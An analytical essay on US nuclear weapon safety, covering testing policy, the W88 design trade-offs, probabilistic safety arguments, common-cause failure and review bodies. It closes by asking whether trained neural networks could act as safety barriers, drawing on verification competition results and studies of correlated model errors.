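In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in the arms control podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Energy Department does this work and already tests nuclear weapons in many ways without exploding them. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests and others thought he meant tests of missiles and other delivery systems. Later statements by the Vice President and the Secretary of Defense did not settle the question. Losey (2025), in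 *Experts*, reported that specialists expected full American tests to lead other countries to test too and catch up in nuclear knowledge, much as Clinton had feared in 1993.

In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that testing on an equal basis did not mean a return to multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere, according to *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. In March his superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out underground explosions, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026).

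Neither man gave safety as the reason. DiNanno repeated the American accusation that Russia and China have carried out underground nuclear explosions, and said this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". Both governments deny the accusation, and some experts have challenged it. Yeaw later told a military symposium in Omaha that suspected Chinese testing justified preparing to resume explosive tests, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. In 1992, by contrast, Congress had reserved most of the 15 tests it allowed for safety.

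On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) set off a large underground explosion in Nevada using only chemical explosive. NNSA (2026) said the purpose was to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, linked the experiment to the suspicions about China. The experiment imitated a nuclear test held in a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic waves. Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosive tests, according to *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, a report on the experiment in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi.

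### Keeping the plutonium in place

A one-point-safe weapon can still spread plutonium if its explosive detonates, as happened at Palomares and Thule. The House panel estimated that a single weapon could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind, and that the clean-up could cost more than half a billion dollars. If the plutonium only burned, the area would be about one square kilometre. A detonation turns more of the plutonium into particles small enough to inhale, which can stay in the lungs. The larger particles from a fire do much less harm because they mostly pass through the body.

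The most effective measure is therefore to use an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident. Insensitive high explosive will almost never detonate in a crash or a fire, whereas conventional high explosive has a high probability of detonating in some violent accidents. The Department of Defense handbook defines insensitive high explosive as one for which the chance of accidental detonation is negligible. Using it makes accidental detonations much rarer, but does not count towards the one-point criterion, which assumes that the explosive has already detonated.

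Insensitive explosive contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive, so a weapon needs more of it and becomes heavier and bulkier for the same yield. Insensitive explosive entered the stockpile in 1979, and by the start of 1990 only a quarter of American weapons had it. Officials had judged it impractical for artillery shells, which have to fit inside a gun barrel.

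A fire-resistant pit has a barrier around the plutonium to hold it in place if a fire melts it. According to the panel, the designs of 1990 could withstand an aircraft fuel fire for several hours, but might not survive burning missile propellant, which is much hotter. They would fail if the explosive detonated, so they are mainly useful in weapons with insensitive explosive. The panel recommended both features for every bomb and cruise missile that aircraft carry.

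### The W88

The clearest documented case of trading safety for military performance is the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. In 1983 the Energy and Defense Departments agreed to use insensitive explosive in new weapons unless design or operational needs ruled it out. That same year, officials chose conventional explosive for the W88, although the missile was large enough for either kind. The Navy wanted the missile to reach its maximum range with a full load of eight warheads, and officials judged the safety benefit of insensitive explosive insignificant because submarines and their bases are isolated.

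The panel listed three ways in which the Navy could have had insensitive explosive:

- keep the range and all eight warheads, but accept a modest reduction in the yield of each;
- keep the yield and all eight warheads, but give up perhaps 10 per cent of the range, which would mean covering fewer targets or confining the submarines to a smaller area;
- keep the range and yield, but carry seven warheads.

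The missile's layout made the choice more serious. To fit inside a submarine, the Trident II carries its warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, which uses a propellant that can detonate. If it detonated during loading, fragments could hit the side of a warhead in several places at once. The panel asked whether this could detonate the warhead's explosive and scatter plutonium, or even cause a nuclear yield. One-point safety does not guarantee against a nuclear yield in this case, because the explosive might detonate at several points. A propellant that is very hard to detonate would have reduced the missile's range by less than 4 per cent. The Navy could also have removed this loading risk by putting the missile into the submarine first and attaching the warheads afterwards, but its standard practice was to load them together.

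By 1990 the factory that made the plutonium cores had shut down, interrupting W88 production. The panel asked the government to decide whether to redesign the missile during the pause. It pointed out that arms control agreements might soon reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With fewer warheads, a Trident II with every safety feature could fly farther than the existing version.

The Navy kept the W88, which still has conventional explosive. The Energy Department completed the first refurbished W88 in 2021, replacing the ageing explosive with more of the same type. The handbook states that all American warheads meet the numerical safety criteria, but that some types lack some of the available safety features because adding them would reduce performance.

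## Multiplying the barriers: independence, review and what the number means

The claim that every American warhead meets the numerical safety criteria rests on a short multiplication. Designers give a weapon three safety subsystems, each a set of barriers, strong links and similar parts, and argue that each would fail no more than one time in a thousand. They count on all three in normal environments. In an accident they count on only two, because the third protects the weapon in ordinary conditions and a crash may destroy it. If the subsystems fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is:

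- in normal environments, 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion per lifetime;
- in an accident, 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

The products equal Walske's limits, leaving no margin. Walske's criteria do not mention independence, which Wolfgang describes as an idea that developed with later weapon programmes.

### Where the one in a thousand comes from

Engineers can, at least in principle, test for a failure rate of one in a thousand. The House Armed Services Committee panel wrote in 1990 that analysis and tests gave confidence that a single strong link would isolate a warhead to better than one part in a thousand over a very broad range of accidents.

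The Sandia engineer Brewer (2018) is more guarded in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*. He calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give 50 per cent confidence that one subsystem meets its one-in-a-thousand limit on failure, and only under one set of conditions. A different fire or a harder impact would need another 700 tests. Fifty per cent confidence is a low standard, because a subsystem that failed slightly more often than the limit allows would still pass all 700 tests nearly half the time.

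Brewer therefore writes that the laboratories "assert" that a weapon meets the criteria. They base the assertion on physical principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement. Independent assessors then challenge it, and the process ends with a formal statement releasing the weapon to the Defense Department, sometimes with limitations and exceptions.

### What independence has to mean

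The general rule for the chance that two barriers both fail is

*P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)*

Multiplying one in a thousand by one in a thousand is correct only if the second barrier still fails one time in a thousand among accidents that have already defeated the first. Engineers have almost no data on such accidents.

*The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) describes independence as a matter of design, in which the failure of one subsystem does not affect another. *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence* (Brewer, 2014) adds a stricter definition, under which two things are independent if the state of one gives no information about the state of the other.

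An invented example shows why the stricter definition matters. Suppose one accident in 100 is severe. In a severe accident each barrier has a one in ten chance of failing, and in all other accidents neither ever fails. Averaged over all accidents, each barrier fails one time in a thousand, and neither failure causes the other. But both fail in

*1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000*

accidents, which is 100 times the limit. Anyone who learned that the first barrier had failed would know that the accident was severe, and would raise the estimate for the second from one in a thousand to one in ten.

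So the figure of one in a thousand has to hold within each kind of accident, including the worst, not just on average over all accidents. Weak links help meet this condition in fires, but less so in accidents that crush or tear the weapon.

### When one cause defeats two barriers

A common cause is an event or flaw that disables several barriers. Brewer gives the example of a lightning strike that shorts one part, burns another, melts a third and drives a fourth into an unsafe position. He calls it a common-mode failure if the parts also fail in the same way, as when a maintenance worker follows a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open.

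Reliability engineers have a simple formula for the effect. Let *p* be the chance that one barrier fails, and let *β* be the share of those failures whose cause also disables the other barrier. Then

*P(both fail) ≈ p² + βp*

The *p²* term covers two separate failures that happen to coincide, and the *βp* term covers the shared causes. With *p* at one in a thousand, the results for an accident are:

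| Share of failures that strike both barriers (β) | Chance that both fail | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | Equal |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 500,000 | 2 times |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |

If one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, shared causes account for about ten elevenths of the risk. In other industries, engineers often assume that this fraction, *β*, is between 1 and 10 per cent for duplicated parts of the same type. Sandia makes its subsystems different on purpose, so their *β* ought to be lower, but how much lower is a matter of judgement.

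The chance that three barriers all fail depends on how many failures they share. If 1 per cent of failures strike all three, the chance is *p³ + βp*, or about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the one-in-a-billion limit, and hardly better than the result for two barriers. If two of the barriers share 1 per cent of their failures and the third shares none, the chance is about one in 90 million, or 11 times the limit. A third barrier therefore reduces the risk greatly only if it is different enough to survive the events that defeat the other two.

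Designers can compensate by making each barrier better than it would need to be if the barriers were independent. With *β* at 1 per cent, two barriers meet the one-in-a-million limit if each fails no more than about one time in 10,000. But showing this by experiment takes ten times as many tests as showing one in 1,000. Measuring *β* directly would take as many tests of the pair as a single barrier good to one in a million would need, which is the testing that multiplication was meant to avoid. Multiplication saves testing only if engineers can show by other means that the barriers share no causes of failure.

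### Arguing for independence without data

Brewer accepts that independence is a judgement when data are sparse, and warns analysts against relying on it without a rigorous technical basis. He suggests looking for barriers that use different physical mechanisms or materials, operate at different times, or are physically separated. A cause that defeats one barrier is then less likely to defeat the other.

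He also wants engineers to write each claim of independence so that others can challenge it. They state that two barriers are independent in a particular environment, such as high voltage, and then complete a sentence explaining why the failure of one would not help to remove the other. They can also ask, much as they would when checking a unique signal's pattern, whether changing the signal that opens one barrier would force them to modify the other. If so, the two barriers may have something in common.

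Brewer applies the same idea within a subsystem, whose parts should have separate causes of failure so that several must fail before it stops protecting the weapon. He also recommends that a strong link's safety not depend on the parts that make it work for intended use. A worn part might then cause a dud without making an accidental detonation more likely.

People can introduce common causes of failure, just as hardware can. Brewer lists three ways that duplicated human work can be less independent than it looks. One event can cause several errors, as when a training course teaches every inspector to look for the wrong defect. People may also take less care because they assume somebody else will catch a mistake, and someone checking another person's work usually expects to find few errors. Finally, people may take more risks once they feel protected, for example by speeding up a production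 line after the factory adds inspectors.

Suppose a worker makes an error in one task out of 100 and an inspector misses one error in 100. If both stay equally alert, an error gets through once in 10,000 tasks. If the inspector expects no errors and misses one in five, an error gets through once in 500 tasks. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, makes a similar argument that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure.

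### The chance that the argument is wrong

The multiplication also assumes that the reasoning behind it is correct. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this assumption in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about very unlikely disasters, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. They point out that an argument for a tiny probability gives only the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The full probability is

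*P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)*

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of accidental detonation at one in a billion. Suppose also that the case has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a weapon with this flaw would have a one in 100 chance of detonating by accident over its life. The possible flaw then adds 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ to the risk, a thousand times the figure in the safety case. Making the hardware ten times better would leave the total almost unchanged.

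One of their examples is the 1954 Castle Bravo test of an American hydrogen bomb, which yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times the prediction. The designers had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction. Doing the rest of the calculation more carefully would not have corrected this error.

A one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw seems too favorable an estimate for the weapon laboratories, because they had to give up two standard assumptions within about twenty years, one about burned circuits and one about two-dimensional models. However, ENDS relies on far fewer assumptions than the methods it replaced.

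For a weapon type with few warheads, a record free of accidental detonations doesn't show that the one in 100 figure is too pessimistic. If 300 warheads of one type all served out their lives without an accidental detonation, the record would still be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a one in 100 chance of accidental detonation per weapon. A flaw in the design would also be present in all 300.

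The best reply is that separate barriers limit how much a mistake in the argument adds to the risk. If engineers have misjudged one subsystem so badly that it offers no protection in an accident, the other still fails only one time in a thousand. A one in 10,000 chance of such a mistake then adds only one in ten million to the risk, well within the one-in-a-million limit. This reply does not cover a mistake about independence, because both barriers could then fail together.

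### Rules that keep the argument small

Sandia's design rules are meant to reduce the number of things engineers could be wrong about. Donnell requires designers to use at least three independent subsystems and to make safety features passive, fail-safe and verifiable. Designers must keep the number of critical features as small as possible without leaving a gap, and they must be able to demonstrate safety without a precise description of the accident.

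A passive feature is already in its safe state and doesn't have to act. Brewer contrasts an air bag, which has to detect a crash and inflate, with a wall, which only has to stand. Sandia permits active features if their physical basis is solid, but prefers passive ones.

Each critical feature adds to the chance that a subsystem will fail, which is why it helps to have few of them. Suppose each one has a one in 10,000 chance of an undetected manufacturing defect that would defeat the subsystem. With ten such features, the subsystem's chance of failure from these defects is about one in a thousand, which is all it is allowed. With a hundred, it is about ten times that limit.

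Designers start with a "safety theme", a short statement of what they will isolate, what they will make incompatible with stray energy and what will become inoperable. Engineers derive the requirements for every subsystem and part from this theme. They record the result in a nuclear safety specification, which explains how the design meets the numerical criteria and the qualitative standards from manufacture to retirement.

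Brewer recommends looking for overlooked hazards from the inside out. Engineers begin with the simplest assembly that could be dangerous and ask what kinds of energy could set it off. They then add one part at a time, repeating the question until the weapon is complete. This also covers the periods when a factory is assembling the weapon or taking it apart and some of the barriers are missing.

Contractors in the 1960s used fault trees to calculate tiny probabilities. Sandia still draws them, but Donnell explains that analysts now use them mainly to find single faults, and occasionally pairs of faults, that would affect safety. Those parts get a special mark, and engineers control changes to their design more tightly and check their materials and manufacture more closely.

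Sampling weapons from the stockpile finds common defects but usually misses rare ones. If one weapon in ten has a defect, a sample of 22 will include at least one defective weapon 90 per cent of the time. If one in a thousand has it, the same sample will find it about 2 per cent of the time. A defect that disables a subsystem in one weapon in a thousand is enough to use up that subsystem's allowed failure probability, so such defects have to be prevented mainly through control of the factory.

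### People whose job is to object

The safety department that Sandia set up in 1968 still assesses every weapon design. According to Brewer, it has its own funding and managers, reports directly to Sandia's executives, and can challenge any aspect of safety from early design to dismantlement. He advises assessors to be tactful and thick-skinned, and never to question a designer's intentions. He also thinks agreed criteria help when designers become attached to their own work, which he calls the "my baby" issue.

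The designers alone have to prove that their weapon is safe, and everyone else, in Donnell's description, aggressively challenges the claim. Donnell admits that some aspects of every design fall short of the perfection that "assured safety" implies, and that some reviews leave managers better informed but don't change the design.

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee panel found weaknesses in the review system outside Sandia. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two joint groups that examined its safety, and most of their members usually reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired another committee, set up in 1989 to raise safety problems, and some of its members had two stars. The panel said this put the chairman in a "career threatening" conflict of interest. The top nuclear weapons post at the Energy Department had been vacant or filled by a temporary official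 for more than three years.

The panel's main remedy was a joint "red team" for each weapon, a group that would look for dangers the designers had missed. No member could belong to the team developing the weapon, and the red team could take unresolved disputes as far as the two cabinet secretaries. The panel also wanted to require officials to show that a weapon was safe, rather than let them rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous. By 2018 Brewer was listing red teams among the groups that review weapons.

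Reviewers can share blind spots, just as barriers can share causes of failure. Separate funding keeps an assessor from depending on the designer's budget, but it doesn't protect against mistakes in a computer model they both use. The panel's red teams would have included people from outside the weapon laboratories, such as military officers and scientists from the services' laboratories.

### Eleven years from remedy to repair

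A safety argument based on a weapon's design applies only to the weapons that have that design. In 1985 a presidential task group under Judge William Clark reported that the technical means to improve the stockpile's safety had been available since 1973. The group called it "distressing" that the government had not begun to modify weapons until 1984. Three years later, a review led by Gordon Moe concluded that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident would remain unacceptably high until the government resolved the known issues.

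Several studies took place in between. Stevens lists a 1974 letter in which Sandia questioned the safety of bombs on alert aircraft, a joint safety study of the stockpile in 1975 and 1976, a study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff that ran until 1977, and a Sandia initiative in autumn 1977.

The SRAM-A short-range attack missile shows how long a single problem could last. Bombers on alert carried it although its warhead lacked ENDS. From 1974, people inside the weapons programme repeatedly warned of fires during engine-start drills and of another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber near the runway. The missile stayed on alert until June 1990, when the Secretary of Defense withdrew it after the concern became public. The House Armed Services Committee panel thought this was not enough, because the Air Force kept the missiles in reserve and might load them again in a crisis, when the danger of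 an accident would be greatest.

The 48 per cent of weapons that still lacked ENDS in 1990 did not meet the criteria, and they would have accounted for most of the risk. Suppose an older weapon had a one in a thousand chance of detonating in an accident, and a modern one had a one in a million chance. If the two kinds were equally common and equally likely to have accidents, the older weapons would account for 99.9 per cent of the risk. Replacing them would have reduced the risk far more than any improvement to the modern ones.

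### What the number means

Sandia's engineers extend their safety claim to accidents that nobody has foreseen. Weaver writes that a properly implemented ENDS design can meet both numerical limits "regardless of the accident type encountered", because its safety depends only on a few passive parts whose behaviour engineers understand.

The House panel agreed with much of this. It called ENDS relatively simple and inexpensive, thought it well suited to probabilistic assessment, and wanted it in every weapon. But it concluded that it was "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that weapons had met limits of one in a million or one in a billion. The weapons and their missiles were too complex to model in full, and nobody could anticipate every possible accident.

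Brewer and the panel agree that no test programme can prove the numbers, but they disagree over whether a design argument can replace confirmation. The panel has the stronger case. A design argument shows that a weapon will stay safe if its parts fail in the intended order and the barriers are independent. It cannot show that these assumptions hold in all but one accident in a million, and the common-cause formula shows how little it takes to break them.

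The panel thought the calculations were still useful for comparing options. At the time, officials were comparing the risks of moving weapons by air, rail, road and water, in a system that made more than a thousand vehicle trips and covered a million miles a year. Such a comparison can be right even when every absolute figure is wrong, provided the errors affect all the options alike. The panel also urged the laboratories to identify the largest sources of risk and develop technologies to remove them.

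Sagan's doubts are mainly about organisations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he argued that large organisations running complex, dangerous systems will eventually have serious accidents, and that safeguards can create new dangers. The B-52 that crashed near Thule in 1968 was there to monitor the base's early-warning radar, so that a break in communications would not be mistaken for an attack. Sagan pointed out that if the crash had destroyed the radar and set off a bomb, it would have looked very much like an attack.

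The journalist Eric Schlosser reached a similar conclusion in *Command and Control* (2013), which centres on the accident at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A repairman in a Titan II missile silo dropped a wrench socket, which fell about seventy feet and bounced into the missile, piercing a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one person. Rescuers recovered the warhead intact. Such lapses continued after the Cold War. Weaver describes a 2008 fire in a Minuteman III silo in Wyoming that burned the cables leading to the missile. Nobody knew about it until a maintenance crew arrived five days later to investigate a faulty sensor reading.

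Passive design is Sandia's answer to this kind of failure. A strong link works without a crew noticing a fire, and a weak link melts whether or not anyone has followed the rules. This is a good answer for the hardware, but organisations still decide which weapons get it, and they took eleven years to start modifying the older ones. They also make the parts and write the maintenance procedures, either of which can be a common cause of failure.

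John Downer's objection in *Rational Accidents* (2024) would apply even to a faultless organisation. Downer, who studies technological risk, argues that tests and models can never establish extremely low failure rates, because they always depend on judgements about which differences between the test and the real world matter. Some accidents will therefore follow from beliefs that were reasonable at the time. He thinks airliners became so reliable mainly because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from crashes over many millions of flights. Designers of nuclear reactors have no comparable experience to learn from.

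Nuclear weapons have even less. Damascus was the last accident in the official count, and it happened only three years after the first ENDS weapon entered service, so ENDS has hardly been tested in real accidents. Having few accidents is good for safety, but it gives the designers little chance to find out where they are wrong.

In Sandia's favour, its engineers claim much less than the makers of an airliner or a reactor have to. A reactor's safety depends on cooling systems that must keep working, whereas a weapon in an accident only has to fail in the right order. Downer's objection is weaker against a metal's melting point, which engineers have measured under many conditions, than against a complicated machine. It remains strong against the claim that two barriers share no cause of failure, because that claim covers everything that could happen to them.

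Weaver concedes that most weapon engineers of the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe, and that future accidents or studies may reveal gaps in current understanding. He cites a 2012 workshop where specialists were mostly not worried about the safety of existing warheads. Their confidence seems reasonable as a judgement that ENDS weapons are far safer than the ones they replaced. The burned circuit boards and the ready/safe switches support that judgement well.

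One in a million is more useful as a design requirement than as a forecast. It rules out relying on a single switch and forces designers to name a second barrier and explain why the same event would not defeat both. If the explanation is wrong, the true risk could be ten or a hundred times higher, and no one could tell from the accident record.

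## What the design argument needs from a part, and what a trained network offers

Sandia's one-in-a-million safety argument depends on parts whose failures engineers can describe in advance. For example, a steel tooth blocks a wrong pulse, and a capacitor melts in a fire. A few such facts support the safety claim for the whole weapon. A learned component, usually a neural network, is a different sort of part, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

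A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiplies them by adjustable weights, and passes the results through layers of simple units called neurons. The last layer gives a score for each possible answer. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights so that the right answers score higher. A network can learn to tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign this way, without anyone writing a rule for it.

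Suppose engineers trained a network on recordings of real deliveries and of accidents, and let its output open one of the barriers in a weapon. The subsystem that senses a weapon's flight for the trajectory strong link does roughly the job this network would do.

### Failing in a known direction

A strong link that loses power, jams or receives a wrong event keeps energy out, and a weak link that fails leaves a dud.

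A network has no comparable safe state. It computes an output for every possible input, including random noise. The network in the example classifies every input as "delivery" or "accident", even one unlike anything in its training data.

The network's calculated confidence doesn't solve this. Networks commonly turn a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose the input is a single sensor reading *x*, every training example had *x* between 0 and 1, and the trained network's score is *s* = 2*x* − 1. At *x* = 1, the calculated probability of a delivery is 73 per cent. At *x* = 10, far outside the training data, the calculated probability that there is no delivery is about six in a billion. Networks built from the most common type of neuron tend to behave like this because their scores follow straight lines far enough from the training data.

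Designers can wire the barrier to stay closed if the network loses power, but this doesn't help when a working network gives the wrong output. They can also penalise a false "delivery" much more heavily than a false "accident" during training, which makes the dangerous error rarer but doesn't rule it out.

### Proof in place of physics

A trained network has no property like a melting point that determines how it will behave. If engineers train it again from different random starting weights, they get a network with about the same average accuracy but different mistakes.

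In one respect, though, engineers know a network better than they know any piece of metal. Its weights are a finite list of numbers, and anyone who has them can calculate the output for any input. This makes it possible to prove statements of the form "for every input in this region, the output meets this condition". Researchers call this neural network verification.

Most of these networks use neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged ("on") and turn a negative one into zero ("off"). Once each neuron is fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear equations. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits, so the verifier works with bounds instead of checking every pattern.

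For example, a tiny network might have two neurons, one receiving *x* and the other −*x*, and output the sum of their outputs. If *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, a verifier might have to prove that the network's output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a crude bound on the sum is 2, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1, which completes the proof. Larger networks need many more splits, and the verifier may run out of time. It may also find an input that breaks the limit, which disproves the claim.

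*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how much the best tools can now verify. The table gives the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on six sets of problems.

| Task of the network | Weights and other parameters | Inputs | Region each problem covers | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
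| Certifying that a control system stays safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Every state within set limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | Large blocks of possible encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sorting sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | A box around one sentence and its rewordings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Slight changes to one photograph | 127 | 33 | 40 |
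| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | Slight to moderate changes to one photograph | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Recognising objects in large photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | Changes to one pixel, several or all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are not failure rates, because the organisers and contributors choose problems that will stretch the tools.

The collision-avoidance networks known as ACAS Xu are the field's standard example. They take five numbers describing two aircraft and recommend a turn. When researchers first tried these 186 problems, some took days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within a limit of about two minutes per problem. A proof here covers every point in the region, which no number of tests can do. Stevens's phrase for the removable capsule, "absolute not probabilistic", also describes such a proof. The 47 violations are useful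 too, because each comes with a specific encounter in which the network breaks the requirement.

With photographs, the region shrinks to one picture and slight variations of it. The proof for the network with 138 million parameters shows that certain changes to a particular image leave the answer the same, but it does not cover any other image. For one set of networks, Ladner and colleagues also report the share of ordinary test photographs for which a verifier can prove such a result. The most accurate of the smaller networks got 83.5 per cent of the photographs right. For 66 per cent, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to two brightness steps in 255 would alter the answer. When the permitted change was eight steps, the figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent, whereas a barrier in a weapon is allowed to fail one time in a thousand. The engineers had trained these networks specially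 to make proofs easier, which reduces accuracy.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the main part of the competition, the winner gave 3,164 correct answers and one wrong one. Even if every error was caught, that record supports a claim of at most one error in about 670 answers, by the usual formula. The runner-up, which two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote over two months with an AI coding assistant, made no recorded errors. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network on the input, but most tools don't yet produce proofs that others can check. The organisers want to require such proofs eventually. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an answer very close to the limit can differ between machines.

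### Few critical features, open to inspection

Under Donnell's rules, designers should keep the number of critical features small and make each one verifiable. An inspector can measure a strong link's steel teeth to confirm that they are the right shape. A computer can easily check that a network's weights are the intended ones by comparing two lists of numbers, but it is much harder to tell from the list whether the intended weights were the right ones.

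Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes internally. One common method trains a second network to separate the activity of a layer into thousands or millions of "features", each responding to something recognisable, such as a city or a programming error. Researchers can strengthen or suppress a feature, and if the output changes, that is good evidence that the feature matters. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced chains of features from a question to a model's answer, and reported a satisfying account for about a quarter of the questions they tried. For very small networks, such as one trained to do clock-face arithmetic, researchers have worked out essentially the whole calculation.

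This is real progress, but a safety argument has to rule out other paths. To show that an exclusion region works, engineers have to show that energy has no other way in. Interpretability methods are good at finding a path from input to output but poor at showing that no other path exists. The features capture only part of a layer's activity, and the rest may matter. When researchers disable part of a language model, later layers sometimes make up some of the loss, so a behaviour that seemed to depend on one part also has a backup elsewhere. Sandia's engineers met a similar problem in Project HOTPOINT and solved it with a barrier that made most failure paths irrelevant. Nobody yet knows how to train a large network so that its safety depends only on a few identifiable features.

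Proof can partly avoid this difficulty. If a verifier has shown that no input in a region produces the dangerous output, engineers don't need to know which weights are responsible. At present this works only for networks about the size of those in the first few rows of the table.

### Response to unfamiliar conditions

ENDS covers accidents that nobody has listed, but a network is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training data, and even there its error rate is high by weapon standards. Lohn (2020) calculated in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that the best image classifiers of the time misclassified more than one image in a hundred. A system that processed ten images a second would need to be right 99.999997 per cent of the time to meet even the most lenient numerical level in aviation, one failure per thousand hours.

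Lohn also argued that performance falls off gradually, not suddenly, as inputs become less familiar. The loss can still be large. The 2026 competition used traffic-sign networks from 2023 that had been trained on German signs. The best of them misread 3.6 per cent of German signs, 11.8 per cent of Belgian signs and 18.5 per cent of Chinese signs, even though the designers had kept only the types of sign that Germany shares with the other country.

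The 2026 results also show how far proof can extend to changed conditions. In one set of problems, the network recognises handwritten digits, and the region covers the ways a digit might slant, as modelled by a second network. The winning tool proved 64 of the 72 problems and found violations in the other eight. In another set, a camera moves by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The tool proved that the network's answer stays the same in 93 of 100 cases, and found violations in six. Some of those violations may be images that no real camera would produce, because the problem lets each pixel vary separately within its range. Both sets require somebody to describe the change in advance, which engineers can do for a slant or a camera movement but which Sandia gave up trying to do for accidents.

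Engineers can add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs and switches to a safe state. As Lohn points out, engineers who know that an input is unfamiliar still know little about what the network will do with it. If the detector is also learned, the same question arises about the unfamiliar inputs it fails to flag. This is one reason for designs that keep the final decision outside the network, such as the one described in *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026).

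A network in a weapon would run on powered electronics, so a fire could also invalidate a proof about it. The proof applies to particular weights and a particular calculation, and a fire can change both as unpredictably as it changed the connections on Sandia's burned circuit boards. In an abnormal environment, even a perfectly verified network would not respond predictably unless something else kept its hardware intact.

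### Independence from other barriers

If one network cannot reach one in a million, engineers might combine several. Decades before neural networks came into wide use, programmers had separately written versions of a program vote, a method called N-version programming. If three versions each fail with probability *p* and their failures are independent, the majority fails with a probability of about 3*p*². When *p* is one in a thousand, that is three in a million.

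Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 independently written versions of one program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, on a million test cases each. Each version was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if failures were independent. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the programmers had made similar design choices and had read ambiguous parts of the specification in the same way. Some parts of a problem are also harder than others, and separate teams make mistakes on the same parts.

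Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. The two researchers limited their conclusion to one problem and one group of programmers, and they did not claim that multiple versions are useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes later work by Hatton, which found that several versions can improve reliability even if they are not independent. Engineers can expect some gain, but they cannot calculate it by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

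Separately trained networks have the same weakness, and the best measurements come from large language models, the networks behind chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Among another 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

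Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and size. Better models may therefore not make better sets of barriers, because their remaining errors increasingly coincide.

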